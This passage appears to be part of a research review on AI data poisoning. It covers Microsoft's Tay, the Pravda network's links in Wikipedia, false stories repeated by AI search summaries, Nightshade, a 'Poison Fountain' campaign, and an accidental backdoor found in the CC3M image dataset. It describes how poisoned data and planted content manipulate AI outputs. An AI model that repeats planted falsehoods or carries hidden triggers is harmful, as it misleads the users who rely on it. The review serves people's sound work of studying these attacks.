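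Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and designed it to pick up the conversational style of young adults from the people who wrote to it. A group of users fed it racist and inflammatory messages, and within 16 hours it had posted more than 96,000 tweets and was denying the Holocaust. Microsoft shut it down, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack on a weakness in the system. This is the clearest confirmed incident, because a company admitted that outsiders had changed how its product behaved. But Microsoft never said exactly what the weakness was, so outsiders can't tell how much of the abuse Tay had learned. Tay also learned from strangers in public with few safeguards, which is very different from hiding a few hundred altered images in a training set.

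The Pravda network is a propaganda campaign of more than 180 fake news sites that promote the Russian government's views. Investigators found over 1,900 links to these sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. Hershkovitz writes that the operation "successfully poisons AI training data", and reports that popular chatbots gave no warning when asked about the network's content. The links are evidence that the material was in places where developers collect text, but not that it changed a trained model, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false article without having been trained on it. The report's summary makes the more careful claim that the material may reach models through training or search.

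The same uncertainty applies to a case from August 2026. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes an online group with 46,000 followers that plants false stories for AI systems to pick up. The AI summaries in the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated an invented report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary usually draws on pages retrieved at that moment, so the cause was more likely a poisoned search result than a poisoned model.

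Most other news about poisoning concerns demonstrations. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned a freely available model in an hour for less than $100. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft research post, discusses how poisoned datasets and models could make coding assistants run harmful programs. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* mentions malware that researchers found in May 2026 in the most popular new model on Hugging Face, but malware in a download is an ordinary software attack that needs no poisoned training data. Vectra AI also says that none of the surveys or analyst reports it checked gives a figure for how often poisoning happens. The company sells security products, so it would have good reason to quote such a figure if it had found a good one.

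### Nightshade and other protests

Some people poison data openly, to defend their work or to protest. Artists use a program called Nightshade to make small changes to their pictures before posting them. If a company trains an image generator on enough of these pictures without permission, the generator should learn to connect a word with the wrong kind of image. Hershkovitz counts this as defensive poisoning, and the method is much the same as in other poisoning. But the artists alter only their own pictures, and a developer who doesn't take them is unaffected.

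Nightshade alters pictures to damage what an image generator learns about one word. The unlearnable examples of Huang and colleagues were meant to make a whole dataset useless, and they largely failed once some of the data was clean. Nightshade needs fewer altered pictures because they compete only with the other pictures that go with that word. There seems to be no public case of a commercial image generator malfunctioning because of Nightshade.

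*Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign that asks website owners to hide links to faulty code where the programs that collect training data will find them. The organisers say they want to damage AI systems, which they consider a threat to humanity. It is unclear how many sites have joined or whether AI companies can simply filter the code out.

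### A backdoor that nobody planted

None of these accounts includes a confirmed case of an outsider poisoning a deployed image-recognition system. Carlini and colleagues also looked for poisoning in the datasets they studied, by searching for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now returned different images. In CC3M they found only one, an expired domain whose new owner showed advertisements. In LAION-400M, more than 175 million images had changed, but none of the few thousand domains they examined looked malicious. Their search could only detect attacks that used expired domains, and their last download was in August 2022, before the paper made the weakness widely known.

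The closest thing to a real case of image poisoning is an accident. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* reports that a search of the ordinary, unpoisoned CC3M dataset found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. These make up about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the share that was enough for a deliberate backdoor in the paper's experiments. The researchers then calculated a small pattern that made models give other pictures the cake caption. It worked on 92% of ImageNet test images with their own model, and on 99% with a public model that another group had trained on CC12M, a larger dataset of the same kind.

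These success rates do not by themselves prove there is a backdoor, since a calculated patch can also fool a model that has none. The pattern the researchers recovered from both models resembled the cake, which is better evidence. The same search found many copies of a notice that an image is no longer available, still paired with the caption of the missing picture. Websites had replaced the originals after the makers of CC3M compiled their list, and the notices went straight into the training data, just as an attacker's pictures would.

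The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that there have been none, because a backdoored model passes ordinary accuracy tests and an operator who found poison might not announce it. CC3M had been public for about seven years when the researchers described the cakes, which they found only because they had built a tool to look for backdoors.
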